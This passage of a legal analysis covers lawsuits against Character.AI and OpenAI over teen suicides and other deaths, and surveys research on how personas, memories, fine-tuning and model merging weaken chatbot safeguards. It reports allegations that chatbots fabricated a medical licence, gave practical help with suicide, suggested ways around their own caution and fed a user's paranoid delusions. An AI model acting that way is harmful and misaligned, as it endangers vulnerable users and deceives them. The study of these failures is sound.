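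The result should therefore depend on where the harmful content came from. If the author wrote the fake number and the model repeated it, the platform has a reasonable defence. If the author wrote only "Doctor of psychiatry" and the model invented the number, the platform helped create the falsehood and probably has no defence. Most disputes will fall in between. For example, the army medic's author might have written that the medic "hates fuss about pills", and the model might have turned this into approval of a double dose. A court could compare answers with and without the description, but a difference would show only that the author's words had an effect, and the model's contribution could still be large.

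A plaintiff can also try to avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons died in a high-speed car crash blamed a Snapchat feature that displayed the user's speed. The Ninth Circuit let them proceed because they were suing Snap as a product designer, not as a publisher. Garcia's complaint about age checks is also about the product's design.

Social media companies are still contesting this approach. After a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and Google for harming a young woman's mental health, Meta argued that she was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms (Law360, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). In August 2026 a federal appeals court let other suits against Meta and TikTok proceed despite similar objections (WHP 580, *Appeals Court Allows Social Media Safety Lawsuits To Proceed*, 2026).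 A chatbot platform has a weaker claim to immunity than these companies, which mostly host what people post, because its own model writes the replies.

The speech argument also conflicts with a Section 230 defense, because a company's First Amendment claim is strongest when the words are its own, while its Section 230 claim is strongest when they are someone else's. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another federal appeals court refused to apply Section 230 because it considered TikTok's recommendations the company's own speech. Goldman suspects that Character Technologies relied on its listeners' rights partly to avoid taking a position on who was publishing.

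### The person who wrote the character

Section 230 protects users as well as services from suits over content that someone else wrote, but it does not protect authors from suits over their own words. Someone who merely reposts a character therefore has a defence that its creator lacks.

A strict liability claim against the author would still be difficult. A hobbyist is not in the business of selling characters, and a few paragraphs of description look more like an idea than a product. Florida negligence law also favours the author because it requires that the defendant be able to control the risk. The author can rewrite or delete Emilie but cannot add an age check or retrain the model. A user who wrote Daenerys for fans of a television series would also have had little reason to expect a suicidal child to rely on her.

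An author who tells the medic to approve any dose, and posts him as a source of real advice, is in a much worse legal position. The author's text is then dangerous in itself, and a court is less likely to protect it as fiction under the First Amendment. But the platform also has its strongest Section 230 defence in this case, so the victim might lose against the company that could pay damages and win only against an anonymous hobbyist with no money.

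### Settlement, state lawsuits and bankruptcy

Garcia's case never reached a jury. ABC17 News reported that a court filing of January 7, 2026 disclosed a settlement with Character.AI, its founders and Google, and that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available. MLex's *Google, Character.AI settle wrongful death lawsuits filed by parents* (2026) describes the settlement as an agreement in principle, which the parties disclosed when they asked the judges to pause the cases.

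In the May 2025 ruling, one federal trial judge decided that claims of this kind could proceed if the allegations were true. Other judges may find the ruling persuasive but do not have to follow it. No judge or jury decided whether the app was defective, whether it caused Sewell's death, whether Google had supplied a part of it, or how to divide the fault. Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She left the speech question open and let the founders contest her jurisdiction over them again. Still, a defendant that loses a motion to dismiss faces demands for its internal documents and then a trial, which is a strong reason to settle.

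State officials have since challenged characters that pose as professionals. Garcia had raised the same issue under Florida's consumer protection law, but Conway noted that she never alleged that Sewell believed his "therapist" had a licence. That claim rested instead on characters insisting that they were real people. Pennsylvania, which sued over Emilie on May 1, 2026, does not face this difficulty because its statute lets the state seek an order against unlicensed medical practice without showing that anyone was hurt. The order would stop the conduct but would not compensate a patient.

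The company replied that user-created characters are "fictional and intended for entertainment and roleplaying" and that it takes robust steps to make this clear, according to Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors*. Such a general notice is hard to reconcile with a character that invents a licence number when asked directly about its licence.

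Kentucky sued the company and its founders in a broader child-safety case in January 2026, alleging that characters labelled as psychologists, therapists and doctors gave minors mental health advice (Bot Mutiny, *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows*, 2026). In a further filing that October, the state alleged that some chatbots had encouraged users to harm themselves (Horwitz, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, 2026).

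Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to the company's intellectual property (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026). The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) scheduled an auction for December 1 and a court hearing on the sale for December 3 and 4. The company wants to sell its assets free of existing claims, as far as bankruptcy law permits.

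A buyer could then acquire the characters without paying for past injuries. Forty attorneys general intervened to ask for protections in any sale. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), they warned that the company had restricted minors' access voluntarily and that a new owner could reverse this. Bankruptcy generally halts private lawsuits against the company, so anyone with an unsettled claim has more reason to pursue a solvent defendant such as Google. The disputed component theory therefore matters more than it did when Conway accepted it.

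## Raine v. OpenAI: misuse, terms of use and a chatbot that adapts to its user

Adam Raine used ChatGPT itself, not a character written by another user. He started in September 2024 with geometry and chemistry homework, and within months he was telling the chatbot about his anxiety and thoughts of suicide. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025, at age 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August.

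The family's lawyers, Edelson PC and Tech Justice Law Project, claim defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death in their *Complaint* (2025). The Raines allege that ChatGPT adapted to Adam through features OpenAI had chosen, without anyone writing a character. In *Garcia*, by contrast, users had written many of the platform's characters. OpenAI responds that Adam misused ChatGPT.

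### How ChatGPT allegedly adapted to Adam

In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines blame several features of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. It remembered personal details, wrote in a humanlike way, tended to agree with whatever users told it (known as sycophancy), encouraged them to keep talking, and was available at any hour.

These features could reinforce one another. Suppose a boy writes that life is meaningless. An agreeable model affirms the thought, the boy writes more like it, and the memory stores it for later conversations. According to the original complaint, ChatGPT's memory had recorded that Adam was 16 and that he called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". After several months he was, in effect, talking to a persona tailored to him, although neither he nor anyone at OpenAI had written it.

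If the Raines are right, ChatGPT changed because it worked as designed, so OpenAI cannot blame a customer for the change the way the manufacturer in *Robinson* could. The post-hole digger in *Hoover* is a closer comparison, because its plastic shield was intact when sold and broke up during digging. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post, *Helping people when they need it most*, that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A jury could decide that long conversations are an ordinary use of a chatbot and that its safeguards should keep working throughout them.

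The Raines' amended complaint also alleges that OpenAI deliberately loosened its rules. It alleges that ChatGPT was originally instructed to refuse questions about self-harm, and that on May 8, 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI replaced this rule with an instruction to give users space "to feel heard and understood" and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. The family says that Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April.

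The timing doesn't prove that the new rules caused the increase, since a boy whose condition was getting worse might have written more anyway. Ending the refusals wasn't obviously wrong either, because a flat refusal could leave a suicidal person feeling more alone, and the 2024 instructions also told ChatGPT not to encourage or enable self-harm. But OpenAI would find it much harder to defend practical help with a suicide attempt, which the Raines say ChatGPT also gave. Under California's risk-utility test, set out in *Barker*, once the Raines showed that ChatGPT's design had contributed to Adam's death, OpenAI would have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its dangers. The Raines would not have to prove that a safer design existed. Their lawyers would still want to describe one that let the model keep talking with a suicidal user but reliably prevented it from helping with an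 attempt, because a feasible alternative would make OpenAI's burden harder to meet.

To show that such a design was feasible, the complaint alleges that OpenAI already had technology to stop dangerous conversations. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that the company allegedly used it to block requests for copyrighted material, but not conversations about self-harm. The comparison shows that OpenAI could interrupt a conversation, but not that the same technology could tell a teenager in danger from a nurse or a novelist asking similar questions.

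### OpenAI's answer and the disputed figures

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations*, which draws on reports by NBC News and Bloomberg, the company listed "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT" as possible causes. OpenAI said Adam had broken its rules by using ChatGPT without parental permission, using it for suicide and self-harm, and bypassing its safety measures.

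OpenAI also denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said he had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he first used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed him to seek help. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the family, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

All the figures below are allegations.

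| Subject | Figure | Who alleges it |
|---|---|---|
| Adam's mentions of suicide | 213 | The Raines |
| ChatGPT's mentions of suicide | 1,275 | The Raines |
| Messages that OpenAI's software flagged for self-harm | 377, of which 23 with over 90 percent confidence | The Raines |
| Adam's average use by March 2025 | 3.7 hours a day | The Raines |
| Times ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources or trusted people | More than 100 | OpenAI |

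Both sides' figures could be right. A message recommending a crisis line may well mention suicide, so the 1,275 mentions probably include some of OpenAI's referrals. The family's count therefore doesn't show how often ChatGPT encouraged Adam. OpenAI's count leaves out what else ChatGPT told him, and referring him to help wouldn't undo any harmful advice it gave. The jury would have to read the conversations to judge what ChatGPT did.

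The flagged messages are more useful to the family because they suggest that OpenAI's software had detected the danger. But according to the complaint, the software also gave the last photograph Adam uploaded a self-harm risk score of zero. That score supports the claim that the safeguards were badly designed, but weakens the claim that OpenAI's systems detected how close he was to death.

Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts matter mainly to causation, though the plaintiffs need only show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in his death, not the only one. OpenAI may also rely on *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), where the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal man had no duty to refer him to a professional. That decision helps OpenAI against a claim that it should have done more to rescue Adam, but less against a claim that its product gave him dangerous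 information, because the pastors were not selling a product.

### Talking a chatbot out of its caution

OpenAI's claim that Adam bypassed its safety measures could describe a modification, a misuse or an ordinary use, and different rules apply to each. The alleged bypass is hard to call a modification. The hole in Plastic Jewel's gate remained for every worker who used the machine, whereas a message typed into ChatGPT does not change the model's weights or weaken its safeguards for anyone else. The message may carry over into the same user's later conversations, but it does so through a memory feature that OpenAI built.

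OpenAI would prefer to compare Adam with Wilson Hood, who read the warnings on his saw, unscrewed its guards and lost his claim. The comparison is fair if someone repeatedly tries to defeat a refusal, knowing exactly what the safeguard is for. However, Hood had to decide to take his saw apart and use a screwdriver to do it, while a chatbot's user only has to type, as he does for everything else with the product. The Raines also allege that ChatGPT itself suggested how Adam could get around its caution. If a jury believed this, it could hardly treat his following the suggestion as misuse that OpenAI had no reason to expect.

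The effort needed to get past a safeguard is a better guide to responsibility than whether the user broke a rule. A safeguard that fails after a few ordinary sentences was probably inadequate from the start, while one that fails only under a long and skilled attack is more like the sound gate in *Robinson*. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 made a related allegation, that some of its guardrails are easy to circumvent.

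The distinction between misuse and modification matters less in California than in New York, because California's standard jury instruction on this defence, CACI No. 1245, covers both. The defendant must prove that the misuse or modification was so extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable, and that it should count as the sole cause of the harm. OpenAI would have difficulty proving this about a teenager who told a chatbot about his distress. If it failed, the jury could still reduce the damages for any carelessness by Adam, judging him by what is reasonable for a 16-year-old.

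### A rule against the use that caused the harm

In its answer, OpenAI calls the use unforeseeable, but it also cites a rule that prohibits that use, so the Raines can treat the rule as an admission that OpenAI foresaw it. They can also point to the software that scored messages for self-harm and the instructions OpenAI wrote about users in distress.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It had some 800 million weekly users, so that was more than a million people. The estimate came out after Adam's death, so it cannot by itself prove what OpenAI knew while he was alive, but it makes it hard to argue that such conversations were extraordinary.

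The contradiction may partly reflect legal routine. Defendants plead every defence they might need, even inconsistent ones, because they can lose a defence by leaving it out. OpenAI could argue more coherently that it foresaw suicidal conversations and took reasonable care by banning some uses, training the model and providing crisis information. The terms would then be evidence of care, which the jury would weigh directly in a negligence claim. Strict liability for a design defect focuses on the product, so the terms would help OpenAI only if they made the product safer.

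A ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm probably did little to make it safer, because a suicidal crisis may prevent people from protecting themselves by obeying a contract. The ban is also a poor warning. Neither users nor their parents would learn from it that the safeguards may weaken as a conversation gets longer, and it appears in a contract, whereas the warnings on Hood's saw were next to the danger.

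The rule about parental permission is more reasonable, because a parent who gives permission might also supervise, but it works only if somebody applies it. If ChatGPT's memory had recorded Adam's age, as the complaint alleges, the service held the fact that should have prompted OpenAI to ask for his parents' permission. OpenAI could answer that no employee necessarily knew his age just because the software had stored it, but that would not explain why the software did not act on it.

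### How terms of use assign responsibility

OpenAI's terms are typical of the industry. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) studied the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Le Chat from the position of an EU customer. They collected 21 documents as they stood on November 6, 2025, and worked through 59 questions. Two people separately examined each service's terms, and a colleague with experience of legal terms helped them settle disagreements.

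All six services made the user solely responsible for ensuring that inputs and outputs complied with the rules, and liable for both. None accepted liability for either or explained how a user could control the model's outputs. All six also disclaimed any guarantee of accuracy, and all except Google's expressly prohibited attempts to bypass the model's restrictions.

Pandit and colleagues accept that it could be fair to hold users responsible for what they type. They object to holding users responsible for outputs, because an output also depends on the model and the provider's hidden instructions. With a persona, it also depends on what the character's author wrote. Under terms like these, a man who types one sentence to a medic persona that someone else wrote may be responsible for a reply that the developer's training and that person's description did much more to produce.

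The study also found that none of the six contracts limited the service to a particular purpose or clearly described what it was for. They listed only what users must not do. This weakens the misuse defence, because a company that sells a chatbot for almost everything has trouble saying which uses it did not intend. It can point to its prohibitions, but it is then relying again on dangers it plainly foresaw.

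The study should be applied to *Raine* with some caution because the researchers read contracts and did not examine how courts enforce them. The clauses also seem to deal mainly with illegal or infringing content and complaints from other people. A user who accepts responsibility for publishing a chatbot's output has not clearly accepted responsibility for injuries that output causes him.

### Whom the terms can bind

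Terms of use can bind only people who agreed to them, and whether someone agreed may depend on the design of the sign-up page. In a KQED report on a lawsuit against xAI, Goldman said that courts have been "inconsistent" about whether updated terms bind existing users, and that the details of the interface matter a great deal.

Adam's parents can also rely on his age. Under California's Family Code, a minor can generally cancel a contract before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. If the minor dies during that period, the heirs can cancel it. The Raines could therefore try to set aside any term that limited OpenAI's liability to Adam. OpenAI could still tell a jury that Adam had broken a rule and present this as evidence of carelessness.

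The Raines are bringing two kinds of claim. One is Adam's own, which passed to his estate when he died, so any terms he accepted might affect it. The other is a wrongful death claim, which would compensate his parents for their own loss. Being his parents does not mean they agreed to those terms.

An adult such as the man with the medic cannot use his age as a reason to cancel the contract. But product liability law gives him some protection against waivers. Under the official commentary to section 402A, a seller cannot avoid strict liability with a disclaimer, and the third Restatement has the same rule for injuries caused by new products. Otherwise, every manufacturer could put a disclaimer in the box and the law would achieve very little. This protection is less certain if a court decides that a chatbot is a service, because the rules on waivers for services are more permissive.

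Terms of use have the least effect on a victim who never used the product. If the man had passed the medic's advice to his mother, she would not have agreed to any terms. Through the six contracts in the study, providers try to make users liable for other people's complaints, so a provider might pay the mother and then seek reimbursement from her son. That dispute would not affect her claim.

### Victims who never used ChatGPT

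Suzanne Adams, 83, lived with her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, in Greenwich, Connecticut. In August 2025 he killed her and then himself. According to Fortune (2025), her estate sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft in a California state court that December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified Soelberg's paranoid delusions and directed them at his mother.

Soelberg's own estate brought a separate suit in federal court. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* recounts the suit's allegations that ChatGPT told him he was not crazy, that his mother was spying on him and had tried to kill him, and that his love had given the program a soul. If those allegations are true, the persona he was talking to emerged from the conversation, as Adam's allegedly did, and was not one he had chosen from a menu.

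OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the second suit because the two overlapped. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death by encouraging delusions and harm to others was "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused Soelberg's suicide by encouraging self-harm. He ruled only on whether both cases could proceed at once, not on whether ChatGPT was defective.

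Seeborg's distinction still matters because the same conversations could produce different results for the two estates. OpenAI can blame Soelberg for his own conduct but has no similar argument against his mother. It would argue instead that the killer alone is responsible for a deliberate killing. American courts often accept this argument, but not when the defendant's conduct was careless because it created the risk of such a crime. Adams's estate would therefore have to show that OpenAI should have expected an agreeable chatbot to make some delusional users dangerous to other people.

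A similar issue has come up in a Florida federal court, where a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. In September 2026 the company asked the court to dismiss her case. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

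OpenAI's position is stronger here than in *Raine* if the gunman hid his purpose, because many people ask innocent questions about guns and crowds. An on-screen warning would also have reached only the gunman, who already knew that shooting people is dangerous. But OpenAI's argument does not fully answer a design claim. If ChatGPT encouraged an attack, as the woman alleges, the defect would lie in its replies, and a safer design might have prevented them whether or not any employee knew about the plan.

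The allegations over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 are worse for OpenAI. According to seven suits covered by Michigan Public (2026), its systems or staff had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning", which would make it hard for the company to claim it had no reason for suspicion. The families say OpenAI should have reported the conversations to the authorities. Whether it had a legal duty to tell the police is a separate question. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court required therapists to take reasonable care to protect an identifiable person whom a patient threatens, but a chatbot company is not a therapist and may not know of a particular victim.

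OpenAI can still act on a threat after it learns of one. In April 2026 a woman sued because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. The company said it had suspended his account the day before, when it first learned of the situation, but her lawyer accused it of refusing to act for months. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and hand over the man's chat logs. OpenAI keeps this control for as long as ChatGPT is in use, so it gets little protection from the concern in *Robinson* about following machines through every resale.

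### The coordinated California cases

In February 2026 the San Francisco court coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Coordination puts related cases before one judge, who can decide common legal questions once. Each family still has to prove what happened in its own case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists *Raine* among five wrongful death claims in the motion for coordination. The people who died were aged 16 to 48.

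By December 1, 2026, the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newer suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say he had no history of mental health problems. If so, OpenAI cannot use the argument about earlier risk factors that it made against the Raines. His father also said Mathias would not have used ChatGPT if he had known of a risk, which is the kind of evidence a failure-to-warn claim needs.

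State attorneys general have filed eight suits that, according to Bernard and Hendrix, mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. A state can sue over misleading safety claims without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death, so OpenAI's arguments about Adam's conduct would be much less useful in these cases.

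In the coordinated cases, the families and OpenAI disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, an issue Judge Conway addressed for an app in *Garcia*. If OpenAI won that argument, the strict liability claims would fail, but the negligence claims could continue. The Raines would then have to prove that OpenAI was careless in designing ChatGPT or in failing to warn about it.

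## What experiments show about personas, adapters and merged models

Since 2023, researchers have published evidence on how a user's persona or adapter affects a model's safeguards. If a developer accused of ignoring a foreseeable danger replies that nobody could have known about it, a court can check what had been published before the injury. Most of the researchers studied open models, whose weights anyone can download, or older commercial models such as GPT-4o, so their results are weaker evidence about the newest commercial systems.

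### Characters written in words

Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) reported an early large experiment in *Toxicity in ChatGPT*. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 90 personas, each a short instruction to speak like a particular person or kind of person, and collected about half a million replies. Most of the requests invited something unpleasant, such as a negative remark about a country or religion. Software scored the replies for toxicity from 0 to 1.

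Without a persona, the model scored 0.11 on average and agreed to 13 percent of requests for toxic remarks. Playing "a bad person", it scored 0.62 and agreed to 96 percent. It scored 0.06 as "a good person", and averaged 0.15 as businesspeople and 0.40 as dictators. By April 2023, then, a developer could have known that one line of text might remove most of the model's refusals. But a "bad person" persona can be expected to be rude when asked, and the experiment is weaker evidence of how a gruff medic persona would answer a sincere question about pills.

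In later models, personas can still reduce refusals, but they can also increase them. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models with personas at first obeyed more harmful requests than the same models without them, and also refused more harmless ones. The gap on harmful requests narrowed as the conversations went on. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested two personas in a psychology experiment about favouring one's own group, and both sharply reduced refusals. But in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on one set of attacks from 53.2 to 70.9 percent.

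### Measuring a character inside the model

Since 2025 researchers have also been able to measure some character traits inside a model. A model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. Researchers average the activations for replies that display a trait, such as flattery, then subtract the average for replies that don't. The difference is a "persona vector", v. Replacing an activation h with h + αv strengthens the trait if α is positive and weakens it if α is negative. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors as a tool for monitoring and controlling traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports extracting them from two newer open models, OLMo-3 and Apertus.

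Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to whole characters in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open models (Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3) play 275 roles, then subtracted the average activations for those roles from the activations of the ordinary assistant. A model's position along the resulting direction measures how far it has moved from its default character.

They then ran simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant persona while helping with code or writing, but drifted away when the user discussed emotional troubles or pressed them about whether they were conscious. In a separate test on Qwen, the further a role had moved the model from the assistant persona, the more often it answered a harmful question on the next turn, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance is a warning sign but only partly predicts harmful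 answers, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant persona and the demon gave more of them.

OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Lu and colleagues found that the user's latest message explained between 53 and 77 percent of the variation in the model's position. What a distressed person writes may therefore matter more than how long the conversation has lasted, although the two are hard to separate because earlier replies influence later messages.

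Lu and colleagues also tested a remedy. Whenever the model's reading along the assistant direction fell below a set minimum, their software added just enough of that direction to restore the minimum. On prompts that use a persona to draw out harmful answers, this cut harmful responses by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on four tests of ability. In one example, Qwen still played its character but steered the user towards legal alternatives. In court, the man with the medic would need a safeguard much like this one, which keeps working while the persona is active. The defence would point out that the study involved no real users and that running the method in a commercial service remains an open problem.

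### Harmless memories

A stored memory can have a similar effect without anyone writing a character. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave five models truthful, harmless memories of users' hobbies, work and plans, then sent them harmful requests. They used five memory systems and compared each model's answers with its answers when it had no memories.

GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 14.5 percent of requests without memories and to between 24.5 and 29.3 percent of requests with them. In the medical category, its rate rose from 8 percent to between 15 and 20 percent. DeepSeek-V3.2's overall rate rose from 9 percent to between 21 and 31 percent. Across all models, the relative increase ranged from 15.8 to 243.7 percent.

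The researchers think the memories make a dangerous request look reasonable. When they added conversations about a single theme, such as illness or money trouble, harmful answers increased mainly in the matching category. A record of the man's heart condition might therefore make his question about doubling the dose look more legitimate, when it should make the model more careful. Adding a step that checked for this kind of reasoning reduced the harm. Developers can therefore test for the general risk, but its size depends heavily on the model and on how its memory works.

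### What an adapter adds to the calculation

An adapter's two thin tables, B and A, turn the original weights W into W + BA. If x is the list of numbers entering that part of the model, the output becomes:

y = Wx + B(Ax)

In an adapter of rank 8, A condenses the thousands of numbers in x into eight, and B expands those eight into a correction to the output. The rank limits how many independent directions the correction can take, but not which topics it affects, because the model makes the same calculation for every word it processes.

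A toy example shows how changing a model's voice could also affect its answer to a question about pills. Suppose x holds two numbers, one for how military the conversation is and one for how medically risky it is, and the base model passes them on unchanged as gruffness and caution. Training then produces A = (1, 0.5) and B = (1, −0.4).

- **A risky question with no soldier in it**, x = (0, 1): Ax is 0.5. Gruffness rises from 0 to 0.5, and caution falls from 1 to 0.8.
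- **The same question to the medic**, x = (1, 1): Ax is 1.5. Gruffness rises from 1 to 2.5, and caution falls from 1 to 0.4.

The adapter's author wanted only the gruffness. If none of the training examples contained a risky question, nothing in the training would have revealed or corrected the loss of caution. The numbers in a real model have no such labels, so authors have to find these effects by testing.

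### Harmless training and weaker refusals

The standard early evidence comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on ordinary instruction-and-answer datasets, then sent both models 330 harmful requests covering uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. GPT-4 scored the replies, and the figures show the share that got the worst possible score.

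| Model | Training examples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

These models are old, but after October 2023 a developer that offers fine-tuning to customers would struggle to call the general problem unforeseeable. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing them that month, and their paper warned that a school chatbot could lose its safeguards through fine-tuning and expose someone to legal liability. Qi and colleagues also tried mixing examples of safe refusals into the Alpaca data. This reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 31.8 to about 20 percent, still well above its rate before fine-tuning.

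Work from 2026 treats the problem as unsolved. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that training on as few as 100 harmless examples can severely weaken a model's safety, and that toxicity filters miss these examples because they contain nothing toxic. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites evidence that the damage depends on which harmless examples are used. *DataShield* (2026) describes the same risk in training services that developers host, and proposes screening out the examples most likely to weaken safety.

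However, fine-tuning can change a model's tone without weakening its refusals. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, including GPT-4o, to sound warmer, using rank-8 adapters for the four open models. They rewrote real chatbot replies in a friendlier style while trying to preserve the content, and deliberately kept refusals among the examples. After training, the models refused harmful requests about as often as before.

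Models trained to be warmer made more errors than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average across four sets of questions and by 8.6 points on medical ones. The average gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad, and the gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. To test whether training in general caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, and the accuracy of those models mostly held up.

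This experiment may be the most useful one for the medic case, because approving a double dose is a wrong answer that agrees with the user. Asking for warmth in a written instruction had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. A developer that tested only refusals would have missed this kind of error, and could not have confirmed OpenAI's statement that changing ChatGPT's personality leaves its capabilities unchanged.

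### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to write computer code with security holes. Afterward, it sometimes spoke of harming people or taking over the world in reply to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers was about 20 percent on eight questions that Betley's team had selected for their interesting answers, but 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance.

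Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, because any training can shift behaviour a little. The effect appeared again in GPT-4o, but only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it in both of two training runs. Three more, including Llama-3.1-70B, showed it in only one. The runs used the same examples and settings but different random seeds. An adapter's author could therefore reuse a training recipe that had produced a safe result before and get a different one.

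The content of the training matters too. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), all four models became misaligned after training on each of three harmful datasets, which included bad medical advice. Some of the models had been given safer material at the earliest stage of training, but this did not protect them. Someone who trains a medic persona on reckless advice is therefore taking a known risk that extends beyond medicine. It would be hard to argue that an author who trains the persona on harmless barrack-room banter is taking the same risk.

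Some defences partly prevent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided misalignment and kept at least 90 percent of the new skill. Another method, which changes the training examples, cut the rate of misalignment from about 20 to 3 percent in the newer GPT-4.1-mini, though particular prompts could still bring it back. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a similar result for three defences used commercially, which reduced misbehaviour but did not stop it from reappearing in certain contexts, including harmless ones. A test that finds no misbehaviour after training is therefore useful evidence, but not a guarantee.

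### How a weighted merge works

To merge two trained versions of one base model, the software first works out how each version differs from the base. It then adds a chosen fraction of each difference:

merged = base + λ₁(version 1 − base) + λ₂(version 2 − base)

If a weight is 2.0 in the base model, 2.6 in the medic and 1.8 in the daredevil, the differences from the base are 0.6 and −0.2. With both fractions at 0.5, the merged weight is 2.0 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 2.2, the average of the medic and daredevil weights.

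For adapters, the equivalent is W + ½B₁A₁ + ½B₂A₂. Averaging the thin tables before multiplying them gives a different result, because ½(B₁ + B₂) times ½(A₁ + A₂) is ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁). The last two products pair one author's table with the other's, and neither author trained these pairings or could have tested them alone.

Even an exact average of two models' weights doesn't average their behaviour. Suppose a warning signal passes through two weights in turn, each multiplying it. If one model has the weights 1 and 1 and the other has −1 and −1, both pass the signal on at full strength. Their average has the weights 0 and 0, so the signal disappears. Versions of the same base model seldom differ this much, which helps explain why merging works as often as it does.

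### Can safe parts make an unsafe whole?

Merged models can be unsafe, but the results depend on which models are combined. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) showed in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* that merging passes on a model's unsafe behaviour along with its skills. Their finding covers the easier case, in which one of the original models was already unsafe.

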